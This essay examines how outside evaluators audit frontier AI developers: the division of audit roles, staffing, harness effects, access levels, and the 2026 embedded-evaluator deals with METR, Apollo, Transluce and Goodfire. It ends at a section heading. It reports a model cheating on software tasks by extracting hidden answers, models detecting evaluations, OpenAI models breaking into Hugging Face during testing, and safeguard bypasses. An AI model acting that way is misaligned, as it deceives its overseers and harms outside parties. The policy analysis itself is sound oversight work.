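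Writing the test is only part of the work, and Thurnherr and colleagues admit that the boundaries are blurry. To interpret a test's results, an evaluator may need to know how its author built it. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a scheme that covers more of the work. They divide an audit, defined broadly enough to include evaluations, into developing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it.

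They looked at who does each of these jobs in nine existing systems of oversight. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at defence contractors and on the power grid. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

For each system, they rated seven conditions as high, medium or low. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risk is, how much it could harm outsiders, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three jobs. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. Radio devices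 are too numerous and varied for officials to inspect each one, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while public bodies check the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps for AI. Policymakers first ask how critical an audit is. They then ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Finally, they pick the type of auditor that fits. Very critical audits need to be independent, so a public body or experts it appoints should do them. Efficiency matters more for less critical audits, and private firms can do most of the auditing.

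On this basis, public bodies should be directly involved in attack-style tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and need more access than a customer has. Private auditors under public oversight could handle standard benchmarks, most security audits, and governance audits, which check a company's procedures for managing risk. Developers, private auditors and public bodies would probably all help develop the methods. Stein and colleagues suggest that even the team for the most critical tests could include senior people from the AI company, alongside officials and appointed experts.

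The case studies support this scheme less strongly than they may appear to. Stein and colleagues studied who does the checking, and say they did not measure whether it works. They assume that oversight is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions. But regulators may have taken on a job because of a past disaster or a political fight, in which case other industries would be a poor guide to good design.

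The ratings are also rough. They measure how uncertain a risk is partly by the number of pages of international standards about it, and public concern by the number of Google News results. Most importantly, the scheme leaves open how critical AI is, which Stein and colleagues considered unclear in 2024. Someone who thinks the dangers are modest could follow the same steps and assign nearly everything to private auditors. The scheme is therefore more useful for showing what people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

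### Where the estimate of hundreds of staff comes from

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. They reach this figure mainly by comparing regulators' staff numbers with the size of the industries those regulators oversee.

One estimate puts the number of auditing staff at the US aviation regulator at about 1,822, partly by assuming that the agency's divisions spread their people evenly over their duties. The industry's revenue was about $63 billion, which works out to about 29 auditing staff per billion dollars. The same estimate puts US revenue from generative AI at $25 billion in 2024. Applying the aviation rate to that revenue would give about 720 auditing staff, reported as a range of 600 to 900. The rate for medical devices gives only 100 to 200.

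The comparison with nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000 auditors, but that estimate is fragile. It is based on about 36 staff and a market of roughly $0.36 billion, about one-seventieth the size of the AI industry at the time. Those inputs would give 2,500. Scaling by revenue is also questionable. If AI revenue grew tenfold, the aviation comparison would give 6,000 to 9,000 auditors, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits, and call their figures rough approximations.

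They also built an estimate from individual tasks, using responses from 11 people at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits. If the risks proved highly critical, several kinds of test could each need 10 to 100 people for a month per model. These included expert attempts to draw out dangerous knowledge, tests of autonomous behaviour, and studies of how people interact with the model and of its wider effects on society. Together, these four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. Testing twelve such models a year would occupy 40 to 400 people full-time, so "hundreds" is plausible but near the top of the range.

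Judging the results of all the model tests would take about 3 to 20 people for a month, or 5% to 8% of the work of running the four large tests. A government that judged evidence from others could manage with a small fraction of the staff, so the choice of who runs the tests greatly affects the budget. But officials who never run a test may find it hard to spot a badly run one. Stein and colleagues want government institutes to do audits themselves partly to build this expertise.

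### Who produces evidence and who rules on it

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, divide the work differently. Evidence producers, such as engineers and product teams, generate logs and experimental results. Verifiers, such as internal auditors, check whether the evidence is sound. Adjudicators, such as a company's board, decide how much confidence a decision requires and settle conflicts. Their rule, Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*), allows a decision *D* only if the evidence *E* supports confidence in it above a threshold τ. The adjudicators must fix the threshold in advance and should set it higher when people's safety is at stake.

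They illustrate the verifier's job with two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and get the same 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised trial and kept records of when doctors overruled it. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. So far, only the first hospital can defend a decision to keep using the system.

The example is a good argument for letting judges see how a test was run. But the scheme has a large gap as a check on AI developers, because all three roles sit inside the organisation that uses the AI. A developer could adopt it in full without involving any outsiders. Srivastava and Sah also admit that they only sketch the institutions and do not deal with cases where someone has an incentive to manipulate the evidence.

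Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* similarly separates generating facts from analysing evidence, but for outside assessors. Buck suspects that the two jobs need very different skills and is not sure that any organisation should do both. He sees little benefit, for example, in having the specialists who try to break into a company's systems work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment. He also thinks that third parties should eventually generate only a small share of the relevant facts, and that companies should report the rest.

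For the launch of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Because this was expensive, OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat the work. Instead, it spent several weeks sharing records and details of its methods with third-party assessors, who recommended improvements. This saves a lot of money, but reviewers can examine only the runs that the developer has done, so they should at least be able to ask for another.

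| Step | Thurnherr and colleagues | Stein and colleagues | Srivastava and Sah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Test authors, guided by government | Not separately assigned | Unassigned |
| Set the thresholds | Unassigned | Developers, before the audit | Adjudicators |
| Write the tests | One of four arrangements | All types of actor | Not separately assigned |
| Collect the evidence | Left open | Public or private, depending on criticality | Producers |
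| Judge the evidence | Left open | Public or private, depending on criticality | Verifiers check it, adjudicators rule on it |
| Decide on release | Unassigned | Unassigned | Adjudicators inside the organisation |
| Publish and enforce | Suggest mandatory reports, no enforcer | Outside the analysis | Unassigned |

None of the three schemes names an outside body that can act on a bad result. Stein and colleagues leave out enforcement to keep the analysis short, though they recommend that regulators link enforcement to audits. They also exclude product audits, so their scheme would miss much of the harm to chatbot users, which can depend on the product's design as well as on the model.

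*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* fills some of these gaps. It proposes that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent checks, and that verifiers apply those criteria and report their findings. Verifiers would not decide which risks deserve regulation. This protects them from the charge of making policy, but lawmakers then have to keep the criteria up to date.

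A simple planning tool could at least show which tasks nobody has been assigned. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a matrix that records how involved each party is at each stage of a system's life. The paper reports trials of its wider framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation system, both much simpler than a frontier model. A blank row in such a matrix would still be a useful warning before a regulator signs off on a testing plan.

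### Why running a test is hard to separate from the developer

AI systems that work through long tasks only partly fit these schemes, which all treat collecting evidence as a job that someone can hand over. The tester has to build much of the system being tested. A "harness" is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, tracks its work and lets it recover from mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published on 29 May, warns that the choice of harness can determine whether an ability appears in a test at all. For example, a model might finish a long task only if the harness saves its progress and retries failed steps.

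Memory and budget also affect test results. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long run, so that the model kept the details it needed. OpenAI also cites a cyber test by AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would have seriously underestimated the model.

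The scores that companies announce can also change. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI gave its score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, as 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published post. The company said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise re-running evaluations under different conditions, which they call "benchmaxxing". An evaluator trying to measure a dangerous ability also has good reason to try several set-ups, but readers need to know how many the tester tried and why the result from one of them should count.

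Developers can help evaluators get the best performance from a model. OpenAI gives evaluators specific advice on how to do this. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool, because users are likely to rely on it. Without this help, an evaluator could report that a model cannot do something that many customers could soon get it to do.

How much to worry about the developer's influence depends partly on whether its help moves the result in the company's favor. In a test of dangerous abilities, a higher score is usually bad for the company, which may have to add safeguards or delay a release, so advice that raises the score is fairly easy to trust. On a benchmark that the company uses in its marketing, the same advice makes the product look better and is harder to trust.

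A developer can also leave out a technique that would make the model much more dangerous, and the evaluator may never find it. Following the developer's advice therefore ensures only a minimum level of effort, and a low score can still understate the danger.

Tests of safeguards need more caution. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, and warns that too large a budget could exaggerate the danger. This is reasonable, since almost any defence will fail against unlimited effort, but whoever sets the budget partly decides whether the safeguard passes. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. AISI still found a single method that got harmful answers across them. A pass would have been less convincing, because OpenAI knew the questions.

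The developer can also affect the judging. In June, the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The same test runs gave very different estimates depending on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

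METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not capable enough to fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had also provided a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says that this review, which both sides understood to be about confidential information, did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

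Evaluators can get most of the accuracy while giving up less control. They could run an important test twice, once with the developer's recommended set-up and once with their own, and publish both results. This costs more, which matters for long cyber exercises, but a large gap between the results would be informative. Scoring rules, including how to treat cheating, should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Similarly, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to register certain internal safety evaluations in advance.

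Evaluators also need advice from outside the company they are testing. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from a network of government institutes, offers guidance on automated tests, mostly tests of capabilities. It does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests, and general guidance can't replace a developer's knowledge of a particular new model.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the accuracy gained from the developer's help is probably worth the developer's influence, as long as the evaluator makes the final choice of harness, budget and scoring. For tests of safeguards, the developer should explain how the protections work and provide the version it plans to release, but leave the attacks and the attacker's budget to someone else.

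## Giving outside evaluators access to what the developer knows

An evaluator can choose its own tests and scoring rules and still reach a misleading answer, because the developer decides what the evaluator may examine. Until recently, evaluators usually got access to a nearly finished model for a short time. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outsiders work inside the company, though on quite different terms. The value of those terms depends on what evaluators can learn from each kind of access.

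### What each kind of access can show

Testing the public product doesn't require the developer to share any secrets, because any customer could do it. It supports claims about what customers can get, such as whether a chatbot refuses a certain request. It provides poor evidence about the model underneath the safeguards or about the next model, and any danger it reveals has already reached the public.

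Testing a model before release lets evaluators look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still delay the launch. The main constraint is usually time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed one to two weeks for a light round of automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for a round with expert attackers and perhaps human volunteers. It warned that the light round has low accuracy and may miss the model's best performance. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks and often shared one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. On AISI's schedule, a few days are enough to run the light tests but not to check and report the results.

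Early access also creates a security risk, because attackers can steal it from the evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using AI models, and that a later incident involved systematic probing. The key was for public models, so the attackers gained little, but a stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be far more dangerous.

More time would not fix the problem of proxy tasks that Barnett and Thiergart raised, because a test score gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test. It will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it may do much better on real tasks. Models can also notice that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*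 describes this ability as a threat to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all rely on such tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases.

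Evaluators can respond by looking inside the model. They can read its raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, or use interpretability tools, which are meant to show what its internal calculations represent. This might support claims that behaviour tests can't, such as that a model behaves well for some reason other than having noticed the test. Neither method is conclusive. The notes, for example, may leave out whatever drove the answer. This access also creates a serious security risk. Someone who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could run it without the developer's safeguards, so a sensible developer would let outsiders study the weights only on its own machines.

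Training records can explain where a behaviour came from. If a coding model cheats, the records might show that its training gave full marks to programs that deleted their tests in order to pass. An evaluator could then ask whether the developer's fix removed the cause or only the symptom. A rival would learn a lot from the same records, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company cannot publish for commercial reasons.

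Staff often know about problems that nobody has written down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Interviews are better at producing leads than proof, because one engineer may be mistaken or hold a grudge. Unlike selected documents, they also carry the risk that an employee can reveal company secrets unrelated to the evaluation.

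Evaluators can use governance records, such as board papers, incident reports and launch approvals, to check whether a company did what it promised. When OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some internal work with Astra, outsiders had little evidence beyond the announcement. An evaluator with the records could have checked which teams stopped and when. Governance records may reveal less about how to build a model than training records do, but they can describe security weaknesses and may embarrass the company.

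Access to documents can be enough to reject a company's argument. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR read the report and non-public material, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still have been low, but confirming Anthropic's conclusion would have been harder, because a reviewer who works from documents must assume that the company has handed over the important ones.

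Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of giving auditors deep access. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. Other industries already use the first method. The second requires the auditor to check whether the summary left out anything important.

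### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell how strong the evidence was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility and recommended use |
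|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | The best of practice in January 2026, and a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Not yet the norm, but what the leading developers should aim for next |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Less again, but still that the company is not practising a major deception | Not yet feasible |
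| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Very little | Not yet feasible |

The lower levels work best if the company is honest but perhaps careless or too optimistic. An AAL-2 auditor can compare what executives say with internal records and interview the people who ran the tests, but might never know to ask about an entire training run that the company had hidden. Ruling that out would require independent evidence of what the company's computers were doing. Brundage and colleagues think neither the technology nor the organisations needed for the top two levels exist yet. They want leading companies to start piloting AAL-3 methods so that these are ready when needed.

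Even the best audit available today therefore depends partly on the developer's good faith. That is tolerable when checking a company's claim that it follows its own procedures, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

A single grade can also hide uneven access. An evaluator might see almost everything about one training run but nothing about how the company protects its models from theft. Grading that as AAL-1 would understate the evaluator's access to the training run, and grading it as AAL-2 would imply company-wide access that the evaluator never had. Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its scope alongside its level, which would solve most of this problem if readers look at both.

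### Auditing the company, and letting the findings expire

Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company because the risk depends on the computers a model runs on and the people and rules that govern its use, as well as on the model itself. They use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, an evaluator could correctly find that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, then wrongly infer that its developer poses little cyber risk. If the developer's security is weak, criminals could steal the model and train the refusals out of it.

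Harm can also occur before a company releases anything. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a worrying result. An evaluator who receives only the model can't test either.

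Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a similar case for government oversight of companies as well as products. He thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training, so the best time to intervene may be long before a release. But a company-wide audit is harder to define than a model test and has no obvious stopping point, and an auditor who tries to cover the whole company may not examine any part of it closely.

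Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it and as people use it differently. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. In their scheme, auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture at intervals, with an extra review after a new release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that change fast, such as the settings of the live product.

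OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a reassuring finding about the first model would have needed rechecking by then.

Automatic expiry suits findings that a system is safe better than it suits warnings. If an auditor reports that a safeguard fails, the developer should not be able to make that finding lapse by changing the model slightly. It would be safer to let the warning stand until someone shows that the fault is gone.

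### The pledges of September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a company, similar to an employee's, which makes continuous checking easier. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to staff.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first major pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which committed the company to embedding evaluators. The essay also argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI models so that work on the risks can keep up. On 12 September, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators' access would be permanent. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised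 independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems. Altman was responding both to a competitor and to the alarm that followed the Hugging Face breach.

Both promises left the details open. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, tried to fill them in. They signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations. It also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as further calls for embedding. The signatories set five minimum conditions:

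1. The evaluator is independent and has full editorial control. The company doesn't own or govern it, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company can redact a report only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
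4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the funding continues even if there are some.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The third and fifth conditions are the most demanding, because together they let an outsider see nearly everything and publish most of it. The signatories describe embedding as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise use a few embedded teams as an excuse to refuse access to everyone else.

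On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work, which makes Accenture a business partner as well as an evaluator. Anthropic noted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

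Four days later OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, is that the company should have time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. This is reasonable for a problem such as a new way around a safeguard, which would help attackers until the company fixed it. Without a deadline, though, the company could delay bad news for as long as it liked.

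A third commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic had signed by mid-October. According to Anthropic, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Altman's promise, because a company could probably keep it by hiring an auditor who never sees a training record or speaks to an engineer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

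On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. METR's six evaluators got company hardware and a place to work. Their access to tools and systems nearly matched that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This arrangement is close to the letter's fifth condition. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

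According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

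This is a fairly good reason, especially for a company that has just called for slower progress. Readers must now trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less reason to play down the risk. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

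OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own subject to assess, and the terms vary between them.

Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim requires a different kind of access: training records for the first, the models themselves for the second, logs of how OpenAI uses them for the third, and the models' reasoning for the fourth.

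*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read raw chains of thought, transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

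METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR can study versions of the model saved during the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

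Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire is closer to a second party than a third party. The work may still be useful, but outsiders should not count it as independent verification.

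| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | Under a pledge of permanent access | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
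| Right to publish | Conclusions, with no company veto | Two reports, including methods and limits | One report, but no results about internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What keeps it going | Anthropic's own pledge | An agreement for a fixed pilot | An agreement for a fixed pilot, with a broader one intended for early 2027 |

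All of these arrangements are voluntary, so each company can presumably end its own or decline to renew it. Anthropic has promised permanence, so ending its arrangement would be embarrassing. OpenAI could let its pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce expire. While its pilot runs, Transluce can take complaints to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

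### Where the agreements fall short

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo Research is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to do so on those terms.

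Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it some other way. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, but it lets OpenAI block a true and damaging statement by refusing to confirm it when the evaluators have no other evidence. Apollo Research may then tell readers that OpenAI refused and how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers still won't learn what the employee said.

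The restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, yet the main argument for embedding evaluators is that a model can do damage before its developer releases it. The Safety and Security Committee, which sits above OpenAI's managers, will see those results in the complete report, but the public will not, and the agreement does not give regulators access to them.

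Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything and the partners are credible, but he concludes that it fails to meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He hopes that he is wrong and that the pilots will lead to something stronger.

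OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most relevant to the claims being assessed. Transluce plans a broader second round, which makes it more plausible that the current arrangement is a step toward broader access.

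OpenAI's other defence, that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, is weaker than it was in September. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter had by then been public for two months, and the group also has a standard, AEF-1, for the terms of such work. Neither is binding, but OpenAI could have adopted the letter's fifth condition and explained any exceptions, as its rival more or less did.

OpenAI has a security argument for starting small. Each of the four organisations brings in people whom the company didn't hire, and a leak of its training methods could help less careful developers. This justifies screening the evaluators and keeping their work on company devices. It is a weaker reason to decide in advance which employees they may talk to, because the screened evaluators are already bound to keep secrets.

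Anthropic's stronger terms have not ended the doubts either. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether the company's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The question is reasonable even if METR does its job perfectly, because Anthropic chose its evaluators, gave them their access and can redact their evidence, and the arrangement does not oblige it to act on what they find.

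Anthropic responds to part of this in its own account, saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Letting evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions is meant to provide accountability for what the company can't publish. Anthropic also accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. These are good reasons to prefer embedded evaluators to no outside access, but they don't explain why the company under examination should control the access.

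### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees the open letter's model as borrowed from the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who work full-time at nuclear plants. He criticizes the letter, partly because of the evaluators' ties to industry and certain charities. The letter does not mention nuclear power, but the comparison is still useful.

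The two arrangements are most alike in the access they give. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a nuclear plant's operator to give inspectors office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, which is almost what Altman promised. Both arrangements also let inspectors or evaluators learn how one particular site works, which occasional visitors rarely can do, and notice changes between formal reviews.

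A resident nuclear inspector has legal authority that METR lacks. The inspector works for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the plant's operator can't refuse the visit or choose a friendlier inspector. If the inspector finds a serious violation, the NRC can fine the operator or order it to shut the plant down. METR has access because Anthropic offered it. If METR finds something alarming, it can tell the company and the public, but it depends on others to act.

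A nuclear operator that refused an inspector's request for records would be breaking the rules of its licence. If a developer refuses to give Transluce the records of a failed training run, Transluce can escalate the refusal and then report it publicly. That may be enough when the developer cares about its reputation and the missing records are a small part of the evidence. It is least likely to work when the records would show something worse than the refusal suggests.

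Leicht wants to supply the missing authority by letting government send someone into an AI company to report on what happened and what needs to change. He also wants people from a third-party organisation to provide permanent oversight by reading internal messages and logs and asking executives for meetings. The evaluators could keep their expertise and some distance from politics, while the government's backing would make them hard to turn away.

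A legal mandate can protect an inspector from the company but still leave the regulator dependent on a government that wants the industry to grow. The NRC began in 1974 as an independent regulator, but according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*, executive orders in 2025 put its rule-making under White House oversight and required faster licensing. An embedded evaluator with a legal right of access would therefore still need the right to publish, in case the officials who receive its report do not want to act on it.

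## Choosing and paying the evaluator

Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers choose most of their outside evaluators, and some also pay them. Researchers call it "auditee pays" when the company being examined hires and pays its examiner. Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies usually work this way. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement can lead auditors to give approval without proper scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

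### When honest reporting pays

A simple model with invented figures shows where the pressure comes from. An auditor finds that a client has broken a safety rule, and can either report this or clear the client falsely. If it reports honestly, there is a chance *q* that the client leaves, taking future business worth *V*. If it lies, there is a chance *d* that someone catches the false report, and the auditor then pays a penalty *P*, which includes fines and the loss of other clients. The auditor gains by reporting honestly when

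*dP* ≥ *qV*

If *V* is $2 million and *q* is 0.6, an honest report costs the auditor $1.2 million on average. If *P* is $5 million, the chance of getting caught must be at least 1.2/5, or 24%, for a dishonest report to cost the auditor at least as much on average.

| Illustration | *q* | *V* | *P* | Lowest *d* at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | 0.6 | $2 million | $5 million | 24% |
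| Someone else assigns the auditor at random | 0.1 | $2 million | $5 million | 4% |
| A fixed fee from a central pool halves the business at stake | 0.6 | $1 million | $5 million | 12% |
| Client chooses and pays, but the auditor has only $1.5 million to lose | 0.6 | $2 million | $1.5 million | 80% |

Random assignment lowers *q*, because an angry client can't replace the auditor. A fixed fee from a central pool lowers *V*, because the client can no longer pay more for a more favourable report. A generous fee also raises *P*, because the auditor would lose more if it lost its licence. Rechecks by a second team raise *d*. But if the second team rechecked one report in five and caught every lie in those reports, the expected penalty would be $1 million, which is still less than the $1.2 million that honesty costs the auditor in the first row. Rechecks would need to be combined with one of the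 other changes.

The last row is the most worrying for AI, because many AI evaluators are small and a fine they could never pay adds nothing to *P*.

The model leaves out unconscious bias. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can favour its client without realising it, and an auditor that never decides to lie won't weigh these costs. The model also leaves out milder favours, such as a narrower scope or softer wording, which are much harder to detect than a false number.

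### The Gujarat experiment

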